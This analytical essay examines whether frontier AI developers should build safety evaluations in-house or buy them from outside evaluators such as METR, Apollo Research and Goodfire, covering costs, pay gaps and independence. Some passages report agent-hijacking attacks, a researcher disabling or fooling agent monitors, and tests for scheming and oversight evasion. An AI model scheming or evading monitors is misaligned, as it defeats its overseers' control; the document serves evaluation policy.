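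Meanwhile the amount of work is growing. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes Barnes describing METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. Barnes said they were struggling to build new tests fast enough, read and answer developers' claims about safety, and do all the assessments companies and governments wanted.

At the salaries METR was offering in 2026, a shortage of people probably limited it more than a shortage of money. If METR tried to hire many more senior researchers from the developers, it would soon run short of money again.

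### Evaluators that can offer shares

An evaluator can avoid some of these limits by becoming a company. Apollo Research did so in 2026, and can now give employees shares and raise money from investors seeking a profit. Besides evaluations, it also has Watcher to sell, a product that monitors AI agents. Goodfire has been a company for longer, and in April 2025 it announced a $50 million funding round with Anthropic among the investors.

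Shares in a small company can be worth a lot. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, and at that price an employee with 0.1% of the company would receive about $5 million before tax. But most young companies never reach such a value, and their shares are usually much harder to sell than Anthropic's are now. For a researcher comparing offers, equity in a small evaluator is a chance at a large sum rather than a regular part of her pay.

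It also gives her new conflicts of interest. A company that sells monitoring has a reason to make AI agents look dangerous, because frightened customers buy more monitoring. If it also wants developers as customers, it has a reason to be lenient with them. There is no reason to expect these opposing pressures to cancel out, since one might affect a general report on the dangers of AI agents and the other an assessment of a particular company's model.

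A developer that invests in an evaluator owns part of an organisation that may judge its products or its competitors' products. The possibility of a sale creates a conflict of interest even if no developer has invested. The most likely buyers of a company like Goodfire include developers, so its employees might make most of their money from a company whose models they had examined. They would have a reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers long before anyone made an offer.

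Being a public benefit corporation gives an evaluator only limited protection, because its directors can still take a developer's money or sell the company to one. METR's researchers may hope to work for a developer one day, but they have no shares in METR that a developer could buy.

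## When does a developer gain by building evaluations instead of buying them?

A developer that needs an evaluation can build it with its own employees or buy it from an outside organisation, a choice economists call "make or buy". "Buying" here includes taking a free evaluation from a non-profit. Building makes most sense when a test depends on the developer's secrets, has to change with every model and must be ready within days. If the result has to convince people who don't trust the developer, buying makes most sense.

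Lower pay at evaluators makes buying evaluations cheaper only if the evaluator charges a fee. METR charges nothing, so a developer saves nothing when METR pays its staff less. The developer may lose, because lower pay makes it harder for METR to hire and the developer has to wait longer for an evaluation.

### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

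Building in-house helps most when the buyer can't describe the service beforehand. The longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to know what she will want, so the contract has to leave the details for later. Coase thought leaving details open mattered more for labour than for goods, whose main features a contract can usually state.

A developer can gain by building evaluations in-house when its testing needs are likely to change at short notice. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator in January to test a model due for release in June, and in May the model unexpectedly learns to switch off the software that monitors it. An in-house manager can move two engineers to the problem the same afternoon. An outside evaluator may need a new contract and new permissions, and its staff may be busy with another client.

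Coase also explained why one company doesn't do everything. As a company takes on more work, and more varied work, organising that work gets more expensive and managers make more mistakes. A developer might need virologists for only a few weeks a year, and managers who know how to train AI models may be bad at choosing virologists and judging their work. So even a rich developer has a reason to get biology tests from SecureBio.

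### Tests that only one developer can use

In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) emphasised investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship, a property he called "asset specificity". A buyer may begin with many possible suppliers, but once one of them makes such an investment, the others can no longer easily compete. Because no contract covers everything, each side can exploit the other's dependence if something unexpected happens when a lot of money is at stake. The greater this danger, the stronger the case for doing the work inside one company.

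Williamson's example of a bad decision to buy is Boeing's hiring of Vought Aircraft Industries to make the fuselage of the 787. The fuselage was highly specialised, and making it required investments specific to that aircraft and repeated changes. Boeing eventually took over Vought's plant.

METR's programming tasks create little of this dependence, because METR can run them on any developer's model. But an evaluator that tests Anthropic's internal monitoring has to learn tools that no other developer uses, and after six months its staff know things a newcomer would need months to learn. Two weeks before a release, they could demand more money or time, and Anthropic would have nobody else to ask. Anthropic could also cut their access, knowing that most of what they had learned was useless elsewhere. If each side expects this of the other, both will invest less in the work from the start.

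Tests also become less informative as AI models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a test as a set of questions, each of which is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage. Old questions become too easy, and only rarer experts can write the replacements. The paper assumes that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty.

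The evidence comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. Its workers typically earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That fits the assumption, but data from one platform can't show how quickly costs rise for frontier evaluations.

Frequent rebuilding favours an in-house team more when the test is specific to one model. An outside evaluator can write one set of harder programming tasks and use it with every developer, which spreads the cost. It can't do this with a test of one model's safeguards, and in-house staff who have followed the model's training will start out knowing more about it.

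Williamson reports that researchers had tested his theory empirically more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly favourable results. But the findings on asset specificity are mixed for companies' internal auditing, which is a closer parallel to AI evaluation than aircraft parts are.

### Who should own the tests?

Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that earlier theories explained why separate companies might exploit each other, but not why the exploitation would stop when one buys the other, since an employee can be just as selfish as a supplier.

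They defined ownership as the right to decide everything that a contract leaves open. If a publisher wants a second print run that its contract with a printer doesn't cover, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it and can ask a high price.

In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, such as effort, and later bargain over decisions that nobody foresaw. A manager who owns the assets of both companies expects to do well in the bargaining, so she invests a lot, perhaps too much. The other manager expects to lose part of any gain, so he invests too little. It is therefore best to give ownership to the manager whose investment matters more, or to keep the companies separate if both investments matter.

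Grossman and Hart applied this to American insurance. An agent who owns the client list can move those clients to another insurer. The theory implies that agents should own the list when renewals depend largely on the agent's work. In property and casualty insurance, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums. In life insurance, where clients are less likely to switch, they brought in about 12%.

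If a developer owns an evaluator's test questions, the evaluator can't use them with anyone else and has less reason to put its best ideas into them. But if the evaluator owns them, the developer has less reason to build tools that make its systems easy to test. On this reasoning, SecureBio should own its biology questions because their quality depends on its experts, while a developer should own test software that works only with its internal systems.

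A developer that bought an evaluator outright might get less than it paid for. Grossman and Hart point out that a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer may be no better able than before to make her provide a special service. Much of an evaluator's value likewise lies in the judgement of its staff, who can resign.

The developer also couldn't credibly promise to leave its new subsidiary alone. Williamson argues, as do Grossman and Hart, that an owner can't bind itself to intervene only when intervening is useful, because it keeps control of whatever the promise doesn't cover. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire and promised not to interfere, outsiders would have had little reason to rely on the promise.

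Secrecy favours building only because sharing secrets with outsiders adds cost and risk. A developer can still share them, as Anthropic does with METR's embedded staff. Grossman and Hart assume that owning a supplier doesn't by itself give a company new information, since it can arrange to audit an independent supplier as thoroughly as its own division.

### Accurate but not believed

People who read safety tests care who made them, and many would rather it were not the company selling the model. Coase briefly considered buyers' preference for company-made goods as a possible reason companies exist, but he set the idea aside because companies also exist where buyers would hardly care who made the goods.

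*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes test scores as a "credence good", something whose quality the user can't check. Neither customers nor regulators can directly assess what a model is capable of, and regulators have to act on published results and incident reports. Both groups therefore have to judge the source of a score as well as the score itself.

Suppose a customer thinks that one in five new models has a dangerous fault. She expects a developer's own team to miss or play down such a fault half the time, and an outside evaluator to do so one time in ten. She also assumes that neither would report a fault that didn't exist. She should then put the chance of a fault at about 11% after a reassuring in-house report and about 2.4% after a reassuring outside one.

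The in-house team may never miss a fault, but the customer can't see this, so her estimate stays at 11%. More or better in-house staff won't change it unless she can check their work. A developer therefore can't build everything an outside evaluator supplies, however much it spends. Williamson lists auditing among the ways companies make their commitments credible, and an outside evaluation can do the same for a developer's safety claims.

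An outside evaluation reassures a customer only as long as she trusts the evaluator. If she suspects that the developer's fees influence the evaluator's findings, the report will reassure her less.

### A simple cost formula

These considerations fit into two sums:

- Cost of building = staff-years × yearly cost per employee + fixed tooling
- Cost of buying = fee + cost of giving access + expected leak losses − value of being believed

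A developer gains by building an evaluation when that costs less than buying one, counting access and expected leak losses as costs of buying and greater credibility as a benefit. The cost of access includes the developer's engineers' time and any secure equipment the evaluator needs. The expected leak loss is the added probability of a leak from letting outsiders in, multiplied by the damage a leak would do. Greater credibility may bring benefits such as additional sales or an easier time with regulators.

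Developers don't publish most of the relevant figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. In this example, an evaluation takes two staff-years, whether the developer or an outside evaluator does it. A developer's employee costs $1.2 million a year, a little less than Anthropic's recorded average in the third quarter of 2026, and an evaluator's employee costs $600,000. The developer would also need $600,000 of tooling. The evaluator has $800,000 of other costs, so a fee that covers all its costs is $2 million. Giving outsiders access adds a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $100 million.

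| Cost to the developer | Build | Evaluator that charges | Donor-funded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and tooling | $3.0m | – | – |
| Fee | – | $2.0m | $0 |
| Access | – | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| Expected leak losses | – | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Value of being believed | – | −$2.0m | −$2.0m |
| **Net cost** | **$3.0m** | **$1.8m** | **−$0.2m** |

With these numbers, the developer should buy from either evaluator. The donor-funded evaluation even leaves the developer $200,000 better off than having no evaluation.

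A developer would switch to building its own evaluation much more readily if the outside evaluator charges. If the chance of a leak were 3% instead of 1%, the net cost of the paid evaluation would rise to $3.8 million and the developer would build. It would also build if nobody outside cared who had run the test, because the paid evaluation would no longer provide the $2 million value of being believed. In both cases the free evaluation would have a net cost of only $1.8 million, so the developer would still take it. As long as a free evaluator can start at once, a developer would turn it down only if giving it access were very expensive or dangerous.

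### What the pay gap does to the choice

If the evaluator that charges had to match the developer's pay, its staff would cost $1.2 million each and its fee would rise from $2 million to $3.2 million. Buying would then cost $3 million, the same as building, so the pay gap accounts for the whole financial advantage of buying in this example.

The developer gets this saving only if evaluators compete on price. An evaluator without serious rivals could charge almost $3.2 million, whatever it paid its staff, and the developer would still buy rather than build. Asset specificity makes such weak competition more likely, because an evaluator that already knows a developer's systems has few rivals.

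When donors fund an evaluator, the developer pays no fee, whatever the evaluator's staff earn. Lower salaries save money only for the donors, but the developer notices that the evaluator has too few people or less experienced ones.

The next table adds the cost of waiting. It assumes that the developer holds the release until the evaluation is finished, that each week of delay costs the developer $2 million, and that the wait grows as the evaluator's pay falls. Building still costs $3 million.

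| Evaluator's yearly cost per employee | Wait | Net cost, evaluator that charges | Net cost, donor-funded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2m | None | $3.0m | −$0.2m |
| $0.6m | Half a week | $2.8m | $0.8m |
| $0.4m | Two weeks | $5.4m | $3.8m |

If the yearly cost per employee falls from $1.2 million to $600,000, the fee-charging evaluator becomes slightly more attractive to the developer, because the fee drops by $1.2 million while the delay costs only $1 million. The donor-funded evaluator becomes $1 million worse for the developer. At $400,000 per employee, the wait is so long that the developer should build its own evaluations rather than use either evaluator.

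In this example, cutting pay by $100,000 per employee saves the developer $200,000 in fees, the cost of about 17 hours of delay. If the cut lengthens the queue by more than that, the developer loses money. If customers also noticed that the evaluator's best people had left, and the value of being believed fell by half, the developer would lose as much again as half a week of delay would cost.

The lower fee is therefore likely to matter more when an evaluator can easily hire at its lower pay and nobody is waiting for the result. A yearly review of a developer's safety procedures might meet both conditions. The shortage of staff is likely to matter more when a test needs rare experts just before a release. A developer could avoid the delay by releasing the model first and having it tested afterwards, but by then many customers would have decided without the result.

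A shortage of capacity is also harder to fix at a donor-funded evaluator. A developer facing a queue at a company can offer a higher fee, which the company can use to hire more staff. This isn't possible at METR, which doesn't accept cash from developers.

The pay gap can also widen because developers raise pay, which makes building more expensive. If the developer's cost per employee rose to $1.5 million, building would cost $3.6 million, and the developer would be willing to wait about two days longer for an outside evaluation. But higher pay at developers also draws people away from evaluators, which could easily lengthen the wait by more than two days.

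### Adding outside tests to in-house ones

A developer can also combine internal and outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge.

The Forum distinguishes three uses of outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own evaluation by repeating tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning. They can test how robust its conclusions are by using their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also supplement the in-house team with expertise it lacks. This saves the developer from keeping "large standing teams across every possible risk domain", which is very close to Coase's reason for buying.

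If a developer is going to test in-house anyway, an outside evaluation saves it no staff or tooling. The outside evaluation is worth adding only if the value of added credibility and any new findings exceeds the fee, the cost of access and the expected losses from leaks. In the first table, the credibility benefit is $2 million. The donor-funded evaluation costs $1.8 million, so it is just worth adding. The evaluation with a fee costs $3.8 million, so it is not worth adding unless it is likely to uncover problems worth at least $1.8 million to the developer. The Forum's position is easiest to justify financially when someone else pays for the evaluation.

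A developer may gain from a review of its in-house results even if it pays a fee, because a review takes less time and access. If the review cost $800,000 in all and gave the developer half of the $2 million value of being believed, the developer would gain $200,000. This may help explain why the Forum says targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability levels and recommends adding independent tests for models closer to those levels. But a reviewer who works within the developer's framework is less likely to find a danger that the framework ignores.

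The Forum also wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information they need. This lowers the risk of leaks, but evaluators with less information will find less, and their findings may convince fewer people. The Forum publishes no figures for fees, delays or leaks that would show whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Its members would bear the cost of compulsory outside testing, so they have a reason to prefer guidance that leaves the decision to them.

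### What would be best for the public?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from the public interest and compare four arrangements: a government institute builds the evaluation, the institute and contractors build it jointly, a funded third party builds it independently, or the AI company builds it.

Thurnherr and colleagues would first identify who could build an evaluation, then choose among those candidates by speed, independence and ease of verification. Four of their criteria concern the risk: the expertise it requires, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the builder has good incentives to prevent the harm. Four more concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works.

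Most of these criteria correspond to parts of the cost formula. Access and classified information affect the cost of access and the expected losses from leaks, urgency affects the cost of waiting, and incentives and verification affect whether people believe the result.

In one example that combines the criteria, they recommend that government institutes test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, since the test may require classified information and extensive access. The cost formula doesn't help here, because if the test does require classified information, a developer without the necessary clearance can't build it at any price.

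Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments fund several third parties to build tests of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological information, and perhaps also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify. They suggest the same for tests of cyber misuse that need no access to a model's internal workings. Some of the co-authors work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could benefit from such funding, but the advice agrees with the formula as long as the money pays for enough people. A grant that covers computing and modest salaries could produce a free evaluation with a two-week queue, which the developer in the example would reject. Thurnherr and colleagues count the price of expertise as a cost but don't consider how a pay gap might lengthen the wait.

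Thurnherr and colleagues' criteria can also conflict. If a danger is urgent and the developer has the best experts, the developer would be faster but an outsider would be more independent. They don't say how much weight each criterion should get, but verification can partly resolve the conflict. If a government institute could quickly spot a bad test, the developer could build the test without asking the public to take its word that the test is good.

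The developer and the public may still want different things, because a developer counts only its own benefits. In Esposito and Zhang's model, private producers invest too little in good tests for this reason. Suppose the outside evaluation in the example is worth a further $5 million to customers and the public. With a two-week wait, the developer saves $800,000 by building in-house. Society would be $2.6 million better off with the outside evaluation, after subtracting that $800,000 and the $1.6 million that donors pay for the evaluation. If a government or donor paid for enough extra staff to shorten the wait by three days, the developer would choose the outside evaluation.

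## What do developers build themselves, and what do they get from outside?

Developers produced 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, so the average card cites about five in-house evaluations and two from outside. The data come from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, which traces each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

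The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of their funding comes mostly from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. The paper finds significantly more concentration among funders than chance alone would produce, which is unsurprising because one donor provides about a third of the traceable money. If one or two funders stopped giving, the outside testing of several developers could weaken at once.

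The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits private grants and contracts. Developers also write the system cards and decide which tests to mention. Counting evaluations gives an automated test that takes an afternoon the same weight as a month of expert work, so outsiders' share of the effort could be well above or below their 32% share of the evaluations. Some of their work may not appear at all, because investigations such as METR's into the Hugging Face incident aren't tied to a model release.

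### Who tests for social harms?

Outsiders do much more of the published work on bias and other social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. A score of 0 meant a report had nothing on the subject, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

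Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. A developer's report gets a 0 for every subject it leaves out. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for one of the seven subjects, so those studies were likely to score well on it. The scores are better evidence that developers often report nothing than that their tests are worse. Some co-authors disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

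Outsiders can't supply some of the information missing from developers' reports. Only developers know how much computing they used or what they paid the people who labelled their data, and only about 8% of their reports mention the labellers' work. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although several developers had already shown they could report it.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another, from a non-profit, mentioned a lack of research staff.

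The two studies hardly overlap. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these deal with other risks, such as biological weapons. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that most evaluations in system cards are in-house.

### What the in-house teams build

OpenAI's Preparedness team, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Google DeepMind's frontier safety staff test mainly for severe risks. Developers publish long accounts of these tests but much less about how many people work on them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, had 122 pages, 36 of them on frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

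Developers can make opposite choices about the same risk. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also compared how companies tested for deception. Google DeepMind had built its own twelve tests. Five measured whether a model could get around human oversight, for example by covering its tracks or evading an automated monitor. Seven measured whether it could reason about itself and its surroundings in ways that would help it do so. OpenAI reported only evaluations by an outside organization, Apollo Research.

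In-house teams also use outside experts for parts of their tests. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave specialists a version of the model that answered any request, even a harmful one. The specialists worked through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish, then scored how useful the model's help would be to a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to success, which automated tests measure poorly. It needed the specialists only briefly, so it had little reason to employ them.

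A developer's in-house tests can serve as outside tests of a competitor. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved worryingly, especially when a user tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did worse on tests that tried to talk them out of their safeguards than on some other tests.

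In such an exchange, the testers have a developer's pay, skills and computers, so they face none of the usual shortages at non-profits. But each company has a commercial interest in how its competitor looks and knows that the other will test it in return. The exchange also took place after the models' release, and it did not cover GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models by the time the results appeared.

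### Free evaluations

METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but they still take some of the developers' engineering time. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a version of it without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also wrote outside assessors a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

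Outside evaluators do some work for free that a developer could not do alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one containing the non-public information they had agreed to release. A developer's own staff could not have compared the companies this way, because competitors would not have given them access to unreleased models.

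Epoch AI, a non-profit that researches trends in AI and tests models, tries to charge companies at least as much as commercial consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise them by accident. It spends any profit mainly on public research. By this reasoning, METR's donors are subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, although the donors also get a test that no developer has paid for.

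Governments also test for free. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government institute, found a serious weakness in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites on its user's behalf. CAISI's experts found two security faults that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other parts of OpenAI's design blocked their use. They then combined the faults with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI had already released the product, so its own testing had evidently missed the problem.

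Government tests can depend on donors too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that the British and American institutes had used METR's tasks in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes also used Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions that Open Philanthropy counted among the results of its grants. If we classified tests only by who runs them, we would credit all of this work to governments.

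### Evaluations for a fee

The largest known paid arrangement is between Anthropic and Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also knows how large companies use AI, which a small research non-profit may not know.

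Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That is $200 million a year from each, nearly three times METR's recent commitments of $71 million. Some of the money may not go to fees, since "capacity" could include training, recruitment and software. Even so, an evaluator that charges fees can grow faster than donors have ever funded one to grow.

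Goodfire's work for OpenAI is harder to classify. OpenAI presented it in November 2026 as one of four outside assessments, but Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using their own software to watch models during training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving the models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, because engineers who help to fix a model are improving the product, and people outside OpenAI can't rely on them to judge it.

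### Buying the evaluator

OpenAI first considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. An OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial deal. The price was over four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February.

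OpenAI and Goodfire never agreed on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. OpenAI's competitors might well have stopped buying from Goodfire if OpenAI owned it. One of them, Anthropic, had put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up.

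In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, a testing company whose software helps businesses find security weaknesses in AI systems they are building (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo had grown to 23 people, according to its founders, Webster and D'Angelo. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that want AI agents to do office work.

OpenAI bought Promptfoo mainly to have a product to sell. Promptfoo's customers wanted to test their own applications, and OpenAI's announcement was about serving such customers, not about deciding whether its own next model was safe to release. For the same reason, few of the deals in this market are good evidence about third-party evaluation. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 it tracked in 2025, up from eight the year before, but those 13 cover AI security of every kind.

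The two cases fit the theory that buying an evaluator makes sense when its value comes from its tools rather than its credibility. Promptfoo's software works just as well under OpenAI's ownership. Goodfire also had tools to offer, but part of their value depended on other developers being willing to use them.

### Is access or staff the tighter limit?

METR used to think that developers' reluctance to share models and information limited outside testing more than its own capacity or expertise did. This was especially true of work that needs little labour, such as commenting on a developer's test plans or placing one employee inside the company to observe. METR admitted that it couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. By 2026, Barnes was describing a shortage of talent.

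Both could be right, because wider access creates more work. METR has six people inside Anthropic, more than a tenth of its staff. Teams of that size at four developers would require about half its staff. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two staff-years for a single assessment of one company.

The Hugging Face investigation was short of both staff and time on site. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or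 was very hard to understand. Better agents would ease the shortage of staff, perhaps soon, but would not give investigators more time at OpenAI's offices.

The table sets this case beside others in which outside testing fell short.

| Case | What was lacking |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-4 | Access: no fine-tuning, and no final version |
| SecureBio's tests of Astra | Access: four days to test |
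| UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 | Access: no proper test of the final set-up |
| Outside tests of gpt-oss | Infrastructure and skills |
| Hugging Face investigation | Access and staff |
| METR's hiring in 2026 | Staff |

Access appears most often, but such a list probably exaggerates its importance, because an evaluator that gets too little access can complain about it in its report, while one without the staff to begin a test has no report to publish. METR once expected that if it had a formal arrangement with a developer and missed a test for lack of staff, both would want to announce that the developer had done its part. A public list of such cases would show how often staff shortages prevent an evaluation.

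Outside evaluators still have limited access, even under the newest agreements. Most third-party evaluations up to September 2026 did not let evaluators see a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's November agreements give more access, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

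Short-term funding makes staff shortages harder to fix. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines organisations that test AI for use in Africa, found that single-project grants had funded some high-quality evaluations but not permanent teams that could follow a model from one update to the next. Kenya's AI safety institute had such a team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as public records show, no computing resources of its own.

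### Does pay explain any of this?

No study isolates the effect of pay on what developers build themselves and what they get from outside. METR's history doesn't isolate it either, because METR raised its advertised pay in the same period that its donations grew several times over and developers began to let its staff inside their companies. If METR now does more evaluations, any of these changes could be the reason.

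The best evidence that pay matters is indirect. Few outsiders had the skills to run OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, presumably partly because of what developers pay people who have them. But an evaluator that matched that pay would still have needed the computing power to run the experiments.

The deception tests are weak evidence of the same pattern. Google DeepMind built its own and advertises much lower salaries than OpenAI, which relied on Apollo Research. If Google DeepMind's total pay is also lower, building the tests cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Two companies are far too few to show that cost was the reason, and Google DeepMind may have had researchers who were interested in the problem.

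Anthropic's deal with Accenture is evidence that cheap labour is not a major reason for developers to use outside evaluators. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year, about 3% of what it spends on staff, so it could easily have hired more testers itself. It went to an outside company because it had promised to let independent evaluators in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI likewise tied its four agreements to pledges it had made at the White House. In both cases, the demand for outside testing followed a series of alarming incidents and public promises, and there is no sign that evaluators had become cheaper.

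Pay may therefore matter more for how much outside testing gets done than for whether developers want it. When Anthropic and OpenAI decided to let evaluators in, few people were ready to go, and low total pay is one plausible reason. Esposito and Zhang suspect even the high market rates for expert evaluators are below what their work is worth to society, and want public institutes with special programmes to recruit and pay them.

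To test this, a researcher would need to know, for each new model, which evaluations the developer asked for, which ones evaluators offered, and why any of them fell through. System cards record only the evaluations that took place. With the fuller data, she could check whether evaluators that raised their pay turned down fewer requests while access stayed the same.

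## Are evaluators still independent once developers adopt their methods?

Copying an evaluator's test gives a developer no power over what the evaluator examines or publishes, so it does little direct harm to independence. It can make the outside check less useful, because two organisations using the same test can make the same mistake. Independence is at greater risk when an evaluator helps a developer with safety work and later assesses that developer's models, as Apollo Research has done with OpenAI.

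### How methods reach developers

When METR was still called ARC Evals, it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to get money, rent computers and run copies of itself without human help. In September 2023 it argued for Responsible Scaling Policies, in which developers say in advance which dangerous abilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic published its first such policy the same month and treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. By February 2025 at least eight companies had published safety policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*.

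Evaluators also give away their tools. In the first half of 2026, METR released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. Hawk's users include at least one government unit.

Developers sometimes make their own versions of outside measures. Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates a version called AECI for its own models, including unreleased ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also publishes estimates of how much its models' progress has sped up. In the system card for one of its Haiku models, it estimated the rate of improvement at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

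OpenAI has adopted tests for scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's internal tests included a set on scheming. That September, OpenAI published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which describes scheming evaluations it had developed with Apollo Research.

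### Better tests, but shared mistakes

Copying a good test lets more people use it, including some with better access to models than its inventor. A developer can run a test on every version of a model during training, including versions that no outsider sees. Governments can also get tests that would take them a long time to write, as when the UK AI Security Institute contracted Apollo Research to develop evaluations of deception.

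Once a developer runs a test properly, an outsider who repeats it mostly confirms that the developer reported the result honestly. That is useful to people who distrust the developer, but evaluators can usually learn more by trying something new. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and found several new weaknesses. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

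A hypothetical example shows why different tests matter. Suppose a developer's test misses one dangerous model in ten, and so does an evaluator's. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous model in a hundred passes both. If the evaluator and the developer use the same test, one in ten passes both, and the evaluator's approval makes the model look safer than it is.

Some evidence suggests that tests for scheming share weaknesses. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo's tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict models' results on its later tests of scheming itself. Google DeepMind's in-house tests also measure abilities a model would need to scheme, so they may have a similar problem.

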